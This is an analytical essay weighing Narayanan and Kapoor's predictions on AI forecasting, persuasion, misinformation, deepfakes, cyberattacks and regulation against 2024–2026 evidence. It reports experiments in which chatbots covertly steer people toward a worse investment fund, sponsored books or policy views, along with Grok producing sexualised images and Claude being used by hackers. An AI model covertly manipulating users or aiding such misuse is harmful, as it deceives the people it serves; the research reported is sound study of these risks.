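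Both predictions also depend on the critics' distinction between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people are biologically similar to prehistoric ones, but better tools and more knowledge let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it. The distinction became the title of Narayanan's October 2026 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). Persuasion could undermine this view, because a system that could talk anyone into anything could get power from the people meant to control it. The critics acknowledged that AI would be easier to control if concerns about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded.

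### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals won, and zero means a tie.

| Season | Bots' score |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
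| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

When the essay came out, the professionals' lead was large and growing. A year later it had almost disappeared, and the summer 2026 difference is far too small to tell apart from luck. People still did better individually, with four of the ten professionals ahead of every bot. Only the best bots come close to the professionals, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

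The other main comparison, the ForecastBench benchmark, scores AI systems against superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. In a later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026, give or take about a year.

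In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably already closed. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. But the difference was within the margin of error, and the institute said its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

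Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI has even matched superforecasters. It has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the newer AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but admits that this comparison gets less reliable over time. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a forecaster adds that with so many AI entries, one will eventually rank first by chance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the "market" questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

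The last objection matters most because the prediction was about geopolitics. Sports databases and climate records help with such questions, and a human team with "simple automated tools" could use them too. The Metaculus results also show parity and don't depend on forecasts from 2024, so the old baseline can't be the whole explanation.

Some evidence supports the idea that little predictable error remains. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price, which amounts to the bettors' combined forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. These results are what one would expect if both were near a ceiling, but they also mean that a system could score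 well on these questions by copying the price, which takes no skill.

Some forecasters have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he judged that they had come close. At the time, a bot led Metaculus's summer tournament, and people held second and third place. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so he is not neutral.

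The prediction about geopolitical forecasting is therefore unresolved. AI has not meaningfully outperformed trained people, but the critics set no deadline, and readers who expected AI to remain well behind were wrong within about a year. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, listed the forecasting and persuasion predictions among those already falsified or soon to be, but it would be premature to call the forecasting prediction falsified.

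The next few years should provide better evidence. The institute estimated that models improve by about 0.016 Brier points a year. If that continued for a year after parity, AI would lead by about 0.016 points, the same lead a perfect forecaster would have over people who typically miss the true probability by 13 percentage points. If noise is the real obstacle, AI's scores should level off instead. The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, which would at least replace the old baseline.

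Even a clear result would not show how well AI or people can forecast rare disasters. In a 2024 essay about forecasts of human extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that track records are a good guide to forecasting skill in geopolitics, but calculated that they reveal almost nothing about skill at forecasting very unlikely events. They imagined two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the other would get the better Brier score.

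### Debaters and canvassers against AI

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study first released in June that reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

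| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | | about 13 points |

The researchers gave the people a good chance of winning. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. By the researchers' estimates, no individual in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI.

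The AI won mainly because it was fast. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

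Narayanan and Kapoor had named speed as an important human limitation but thought it irrelevant in most areas. In persuasion it proved decisive, which counts against their view. In their favor, the AI was no more persuasive per message than a well-prepared person. Their prediction also mentioned people with tools, and a debater with software that finds facts and drafts replies might catch up. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test debaters with such software.

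Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting 2,888 participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and others first talked to Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with people who had discussed something else, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and Claude about 21 pence more.

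### Is giving to charity against your own interest?

The prediction was about persuading people to *act* against their own self-interest. Someone whose support for a policy rises from 40 to 53 on a scale has not acted and has lost nothing, and the new opinion might even serve their interests better. So the first three experiments do not test the literal prediction.

People often give to charity because they care about the cause, so although a donation is an action that costs money, a good argument may simply help them do what they already wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection before the experiment, so they did not invent it to explain away the result. Their essay discussed an earlier test in which an AI model tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They argued that because people often donate voluntarily, the test revealed little about whether AI could persuade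 someone to do something dangerous. Giving away part of £1 is an even weaker test.

An experiment on investment came closer to the literal prediction. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from every contribution and 9 percent of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3 percent. For someone who contributed 45 units at a time, A left (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units of each contribution before growth, and B left (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8. Both funds grew at the same rate, so A was better whatever the market did. For someone who contributed 100 units at a time, B was always better.

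Without advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose the better fund. The share fell to 48.8 percent when a human lay adviser secretly pushed the worse fund, and to 35.2 percent when a chatbot did. The human advisers earned £2.50 if they succeeded. The chatbot was GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model, and the investors using it knew that the bank supposedly providing it might profit from their choice. The same chatbot did no more damage in another group, where no bank was mentioned, so a warning about a conflict of interest seems to have given people little protection.

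This counts against the prediction, since a person who picks a fund that is certain to pay less acts against their own interest, even if they don't know it. But the lay advisers were not trained. Greubel and colleagues also tested people who said they worked as financial advisers, and the gap was smaller but remained. Only 200 investors took part in that comparison, which the researchers called exploratory.

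The stakes were also tiny. Under the study's payment formula, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than ten pence on average. People may have followed the chatbot because checking its sums was not worth the effort. They would probably be more careful if their life savings were at stake, or if a chatbot asked them for the password to a company's computers.

A shopping experiment provides further evidence that AI can steer people's choices, though not that it can make them harm themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a free e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. Chatbots that promoted sponsored books nearly tripled the rate at which people chose them. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so people who took one may have been just as happy with it. The experiment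 also included no human salespeople for comparison.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these experiments put people in a conversation with a persuader. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes while it also tried to influence them.

Researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they divided the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's assistant argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, but the third group also had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly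 argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because it seldom took place. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of the first group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the assistant's home screen, but 40 percent of the group still never saw the argument. Even when people see it, a passing remark evidently persuades much less than a full argument. If the hidden persuasion had no effect on the people who never saw the argument, its average effect on the others was about 0.06 standard deviations,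 a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That seems right for hidden persuasion on a subject people rarely discuss. But their study covered only one policy, which the chatbot could mention at most once per conversation. It also did not compare AI with human persuaders, so it does not support the prediction that AI would be no better than they are.

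It does support the distinction between intelligence and power, because the ability to win an argument gives a system little influence over people who never start one. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli similarly accepts that AI is superhuman at persuasion in studies but finds no evidence that it persuades people outside them, though every political campaign and intelligence agency could use it. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to get people to spend 14 minutes in a persuasive conversation with an AI unless someone pays them.

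### Literal and broader readings

| Call (April 2025) | Literal reading | Broader reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting | **Open.** AI has matched trained people at forecasting geopolitical events but has not meaningfully outperformed them. | **Open.** AI may already be ahead on questions of any kind that depend mostly on data. |
| Persuasion | **Open.** The closest test of acting against self-interest went against the call, but with tiny stakes and few trained persuaders. | **Failed.** AI changes opinions and raises donations better than trained people do. |

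The evidence on the broader reading of the forecasting prediction comes from ForecastBench. In July 2026, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on its database questions. Those rankings were preliminary and used human forecasts from 2024.

It is fair to read the persuasion prediction broadly, because Narayanan and Kapoor based it on a general claim that trained people are already near the limit of what is possible in persuasion. Champion debaters shifted opinions by about 8 points and AI by about 13, so the debaters were not near the limit, at least in text conversations. The prediction may still hold as worded, since it covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest, but the reason they gave for it was wrong.

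The persuasion prediction, taken literally, may stay unresolved for a long time, because researchers cannot ethically try to talk people into serious harm. They could still run a much better test than any so far by repeating the fund experiment with losses large enough to matter, using experienced salespeople as the human advisers, and warning the investors that their adviser may be working against them.

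## Did they underrate misinformation and other misuse?

Political misinformation was the misuse of generative AI that people feared most in 2023 and 2024, and Narayanan and Kapoor were more accurate about it than those who predicted a flood. They also warned early, and correctly, about sexual deepfakes and voice-cloning scams. Their record on cyberattacks is harder to judge. In 2025 they expected AI to strengthen defenders, but a year later they accepted that it might give attackers an advantage for a time.

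### Cheap lies and scarce attention

In December 2022, Gary Marcus wrote in the Scientific American article *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* that language models were "almost certain to flood society with a tidal wave of misinformation". Narayanan and Kapoor rejected such claims that month in their first AI as Normal Technology post on ChatGPT, where they said they did not think the web would soon "drown in an ocean of misinformation".

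They explained why in March 2023. Meta had offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access, but someone leaked it within about a week. Many experts expected an explosion of scams and disinformation. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that models nearly as capable had been available for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They doubted that malicious use was going unnoticed, because people had caught many lazy or careless uses. Students had handed in machine-written essays, machine-written submissions had overwhelmed a science-fiction magazine, and a university had used a chatbot to write condolences to its students after a shooting.

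Their main argument was that lies were already cheap to produce, and that the hard part is getting people to see them. Some invented figures show when this matters. Suppose a fake costs $300 to make by hand and $1 to make with AI:

| Operation | Cost of reaching people | Total by hand | Total with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fake, shown to a large audience | $10,000 | $10,300 | $10,001 |
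| 1,000 fakes, each tailored to one person | $10,000 | $310,000 | $11,000 |

AI cuts the cost of the first operation by 3 percent and of the second by 96 percent, so the argument is strong for propaganda aimed at everyone and weak for messages aimed at individuals. A reader of *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (AI as Normal Technology) made much the same objection in 2023. *Disinformation with LLMs* (Interconnects) argued that AI might change how disinformation spreads as well as how people produce it.

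Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this in their LLaMA post, where they called personalised conversation "probably the biggest threat" from language models in both disinformation and fraud. That looks perceptive now that AI has out-argued champion debaters in experiments, although few people seek out such conversations.

Their colleague Matthew Salganik asked whether malicious uses might be harder to detect, as some animals are harder for biologists to count. Narayanan thought this was implausible, because software can estimate how much of a large collection of text is machine-written even though it often misjudges single texts. But researchers can do this only with text they can collect, which excludes most private messages.

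The post also said that people should rethink the risk if a few more months passed without reports of malicious misuse. The reports did come, and by October 2026 OpenAI had been publishing its own for two and a half years. Since people do use language models for propaganda, the useful question now is how much they achieve by it.

### What 78 election deepfakes were for

Countries with about half of the world's people held elections in 2024, and many commentators expected deepfakes to play a large part. That December, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Narayanan and Kapoor. They took every case from the magazine WIRED's worldwide database, sorted the cases by whether anyone had meant to deceive, and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI.

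In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to read out his typed messages, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or their supporters were campaigning, the aim seemed to be to improve the campaign's material. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive cases among the other 74.

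Each of the deceptive fakes could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars or less, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor. Fakes made without AI, known as "cheap fakes", were also far more common. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the American election, found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. One cheap fake from India cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, making him seem to predict his opponent's victory.

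The two critics concluded that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. People are more likely to accept a crude fake that fits what they already believe than a polished one that doesn't, so extra fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans.

This study is good evidence that AI did not transform the elections of 2024, but its numbers are less reliable than they look. The database includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported, and a convincing deepfake is harder to notice than a crude edit. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it began earlier. The number of cases also doesn't measure how many people saw each one. Narayanan and Kapoor were checking their own prediction, using their own judgement of intent and cost.

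Others reached similar conclusions. In July 2024 the trade magazine Government Technology reported that data from Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, showed no "overwhelming flood" of generated content. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, wrote that the study of 78 deepfakes matched his own analysis. He also told PolitiFact, for its article *Not the AI election*, that AI had not driven two of the main falsehoods before the US election, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

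PolitiFact also quoted a researcher, Daniel Schiff, who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. This is a gap in the argument from demand, because a fake that reaches only committed partisans will not change their votes but may still make them angrier and more certain.

Narayanan and Kapoor also looked past 2024, denying that it was "just a matter of time" before better technology made AI disinformation more effective. It is too early to judge this claim. *Deepfakes Flood the 2026 Midterms as Federal Regulators Sit Paralyzed* (2026), an alarmed post from March on the blog Intelligibberish, discusses a deepfake from Georgia's Senate race that carried a disclaimer, and cites research finding that viewers often miss or ignore such labels. But one video is not enough to show a flood, and a month after the midterms there is little systematic evidence about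 how much such videos mattered.

### Two campaigns with false fronts

The best recent evidence about covert propaganda is OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, an October 2026 report on one Russian and one Iranian campaign.

The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published seems to have been those employees' own research. The operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. But they also used it to write updates for their bosses, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*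 (Huo, 2026). *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that OpenAI mostly did not see them create campaign material, and that OpenAI gave the operation the highest impact rating of any it has disrupted.

An Iranian influence operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operation also used AI to write many social media comments, which attracted little attention.

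These campaigns fit the LLaMA post well. The mass-produced comments, where AI saved the most labour, achieved the least. Operators succeeded when they had a way of reaching an audience, such as a plausible institution or a byline in a real news outlet. But AI probably helped with that too, because a chatbot makes it much easier to maintain a fake journalist who has to write fluent English for a dozen editors. OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own products, so an operator who used a downloaded model would not appear in its reports.

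### A flood of machine text

Far more of the web is now machine-written. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in October 2025 that AI had written about half of new English-language articles online. It also found that people had written 86 percent of the articles in Google's search results. Software that detects AI text makes mistakes, so neither figure is exact, but the difference between them is what one would expect if reaching readers is harder than producing text.

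The argument works less well for sites that have to consider everything people submit. Researchers use arXiv to share papers before a journal has reviewed them. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On October 1 it limited each person to two submissions a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

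The work of writing a paper used to limit how many papers people submitted to arXiv. AI has greatly reduced that work, and the burden has moved to the moderators. The same thing happened to Stack Overflow within a week of ChatGPT's release. Narayanan and Kapoor described that case in the post that rejected the idea of an "ocean of misinformation", and called it the first prominent use of language models for misinformation. They had seen the problem but did not predict how widely it would spread.

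A paper with little substance isn't necessarily false, and it does harm mostly by wasting time. The critics' prediction held for political deception. For low-quality text, it is fairer to say that the prediction partly held, since a great deal of such text has appeared, but most of it reaches few readers and much of it isn't misinformation.

### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

Narayanan and Kapoor took some kinds of misuse seriously. In June 2023 they complained that the focus on disinformation was drawing attention away from people AI was already hurting. *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, singled out two kinds of misuse against which they thought existing defences fell short.

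One was sexual imagery made without the subject's consent. In 2019, 96 percent of deepfakes shared online were pornographic, and over 90 percent of the victims were women. Photoshop had long made such pictures possible, but AI made them quick and cheap to produce and let anyone with a laptop make fake videos. The other was voice cloning. Scammers needed only about a minute of recorded speech to imitate a relative or a boss, and one employee had already transferred €220,000 to a foreign account on what sounded like his boss's orders.

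They saw that neither crime needs a large audience. A single image can devastate the person it shows, and a scammer needs to convince only one victim. These cases resemble the one in the second row of the table of costs above, where AI makes the biggest difference.

Both problems grew. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Around New Year 2026, users of X used its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Still, the critics were describing harm that had already begun, which is easier than predicting it.

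They were less worried about spear phishing, in which criminals write to a particular person while posing as someone that person trusts. They argued that a click on a bad link only begins an attack, and that email filters, browsers and operating systems stop many of the later steps. A 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues partly supports their view. About 54 percent of recipients clicked on links in emails that AI had researched and written, the same share as for emails by human experts, but using AI took far less labour. It is much less clear how many such clicks now lead to theft.

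In the LLaMA post, Narayanan and Kapoor had also claimed that spammers' main difficulty is finding gullible people. They cited a well-known paper arguing that Nigerian scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. They later added an objection from Jenna Burrell, who had done years of research in the country and found no evidence that scammers do this, and they accepted it as a compelling reason not to rely on the paper.

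### Can a model be safe in itself?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 post on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that developers cannot build a model that refuses every harmful request, because the harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email may ask someone to open an attachment before a deadline, as thousands of honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the criminal has no reason to show to the model. A model that refused to write any such email would be useless to most office workers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted most defences to be "downstream", at the places where an attack has to succeed, such as the victim's inbox.

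They allowed some exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. At first they also listed sexual images of adults made without consent. After a reader objected, they agreed that a model can't determine whether the person shown consented. They added that refusing all requests for nude images is an acceptable restriction, but refusing to write emails is not.

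Grok's images show how much that exception matters, because the quickest remedy was to restrict what Grok would do, which its developer eventually did. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued against ruling out any one place for safety measures, because some belong in the model, others belong in the surrounding system, and choosing between them takes skill. This objection applies more to the critics' title than to their text, where they accept that training models to refuse some requests is useful.

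Their claim is strongest for open models, whose developers let anyone download the parameters. Anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot monitor its use or take it back. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* likewise concludes that safeguards work modestly well on models a company hosts but cannot stop sophisticated users of open ones.

### How much harm does an open model add?

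Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to know the marginal risk of open models, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a model explains something that any search engine would find, its marginal risk may be close to zero, even if the explanation looks alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor did not conclude that developers should stop releasing open models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

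1. Specify who might do what with the model.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Present evidence of how much harm the release would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Showing that a model can write a good scam email is only the first step in assessing the phishing risk. Researchers still have to ask how many such emails criminals already send and how many the filters catch.

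The post on model safety reported that this method had shown a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws and a substantial one from sexual deepfakes. The paper's abstract is more cautious, calling existing research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. This lack of evidence does not show that models add no risk. But the claim about software flaws was reasonable for the models of early 2024, which were worse at finding them than the specialised tools attackers already had.

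The method has a weakness when models keep improving, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten successive models each raise the number of successful attacks by 10 percent. An assessor could call each increase small, but together they multiply the attacks by 2.6. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly warns that a comparison made on release day does not establish how much harm a model may later enable, since users can retrain it. It adds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools, two years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for such comparisons.

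### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

An AI system that can help a criminal find a flaw in a program can also help the program's owner find it first. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the advantage to them. Defenders can examine their own systems more closely than outsiders can, and once they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it. Restricting AI could therefore backfire by leaving defenders without it while determined attackers trained their own models.

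They had a good precedent in programs that test software by feeding it large numbers of random inputs. For years, these programs have found flaws far faster than people can. Anyone can download them, and they have become standard defensive tools.

AI has since become much better at both jobs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did most of the work, and the hackers broke into a few of them. In 2023 the critics wrote that technical expertise was not a bottleneck for cybercriminals. Even if that is true, a tool that replaces most of a skilled team could matter. The critics also said that real attacks with language models would count against releasing open ones. These hackers used a closed model, and Anthropic could detect them and close their accounts, which supports the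 critics' view that monitoring is an important advantage of closed models.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected companies and software projects access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their flaws first. The critics had hoped AI would help defenders in this way, but here it depended on a company restricting access to its model.

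Finding a flaw is also not enough, because somebody has to install the fix. If a hospital takes 30 days to install it and criminals need 60 days to exploit the flaw after it becomes public, the hospital is safe. If AI cuts the criminals' time to 5 days, the hospital is exposed for 25 days, even if AI wrote the fix in a minute.

This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because their larger theory is that organisations are slow to adopt new technology, and they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for any organisation to change. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan had summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." By May 2026, he and Kapoor were writing that AI might "once again upset the offense-defense balance", and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at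 real risk.

They still preferred to improve those defences, and nobody has measured the overall balance well enough to prove them wrong. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that, because of this uncertainty, ideology drives the debate more than evidence does.

### Derek Thompson and extraordinary measures

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) called the essay on normal technology one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI. He largely agreed with it about jobs, but not about danger. Citing cyberattacks and biological weapons, he argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because it acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. He thought this compels governments to adopt "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

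Narayanan and Kapoor answered two weeks later, in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", so they proposed three marks of such action:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that has not yet happened.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
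- It bypasses normal government, for example through emergency powers.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The critics did not object to every restriction on AI. They considered voluntary testing before release a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare, and they considered American limits on chip exports modest.

Their main objection was that strict control would not work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hide. AI has no such bottleneck, and by their estimate open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to license models, then restrict open ones, and perhaps eventually control what researchers may publish. They recalled that the United States once treated encryption software as a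 weapon and investigated a programmer for releasing it, though encryption later made online banking possible.

They recommended resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means paying experts to find security flaws in hospitals and schools as well as in technology companies. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA more strictly and tracking dangerous materials more closely. These measures help whether the attacker used an open model, a foreign one or none at all.

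Thompson's side can answer, with good reason, that even if restrictions gain only a few months, defenders may use that time to fix the worst flaws, as Project Glasswing tried to do. The case is stronger in biology, because a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, while a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Resilience also needs a government that can pass laws, fund hospitals and coordinate agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this, yet they are asking it to do something harder than imposing restrictions.

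Their best reply is that delay achieves little without preparation. A country that relied on keeping models secret instead of building defences would be very vulnerable if someone found a much cheaper way to train such models, or if another country released one.

The two positions are partly compatible, since a government could delay the release of the most dangerous models and use the time to strengthen hospitals. LawAI, a research institute, argues that the state should start now to build up its ability to act, because nobody knows which dangers will appear. RAND, an American think tank, says that countries that manage AI risks well may gain an advantage over their rivals. The positions conflict when a model seems too dangerous to release at all, and the critics have not said how dangerous such a model would have to be. Thompson, who calls for extraordinary regulation, is just as vague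 about the limits of government power.

| Call | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| The web will not soon drown in misinformation (December 2022). | Held for political deception, partly held for low-quality text |
| The difficulty in spreading disinformation is distribution, not production (March 2023). | Partly held |
| Generative AI makes sexual deepfakes and voice-cloning scams more harmful, and current defences fall short (June 2023). | Held |
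| Generative AI will not make spear phishing radically more effective (June 2023). | Open |
| Open models add little risk from automated searches for software flaws (March 2024). | Held for the models of the time |
| Better technology will not make AI disinformation more effective in elections (December 2024). | Open |
| Giving defenders powerful AI often tips the balance in their favour (April 2025). | Open |

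The last of these matters most for policy. Researchers could test it by tracking how long hospitals, schools and local governments take to install fixes for software flaws, and how soon attackers exploit those flaws. If open models reach the level of Mythos Preview while those institutions still take weeks to install fixes, the case for delaying such models will be much stronger.

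## Is AI spreading through the economy like a normal technology?

So far AI has mostly spread through the economy like a normal technology, although software and AI companies' sales are changing much faster than the rest of the economy. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, because workplaces change slowly however capable the models are. By late 2026 there was no sign of mass unemployment. The clearest effect on jobs was that employers hired fewer young people for work that AI can do. Twenty months is too short to test a prediction about decades, and Narayanan has since made an exception for self-improving AI, which makes the prediction harder to refute.

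### From a new method to a reorganised workplace

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies with large effects, such as electricity and the internet. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He and Kapoor chose the word "normal" to oppose people who treat AI as something like a new species, to which the history of earlier technologies would not apply.

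"AI as Normal Technology" uses its title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice to treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Evidence can count against the description and the prediction, but the advice also depends on what people value.

The prediction rests on a chain of four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give an example, a measure and some obstacles for each stage:

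| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials comparing people with and without the product | Unreliability, safety, and the last details of making a product work |
| Early use | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time |
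| Reorganisation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

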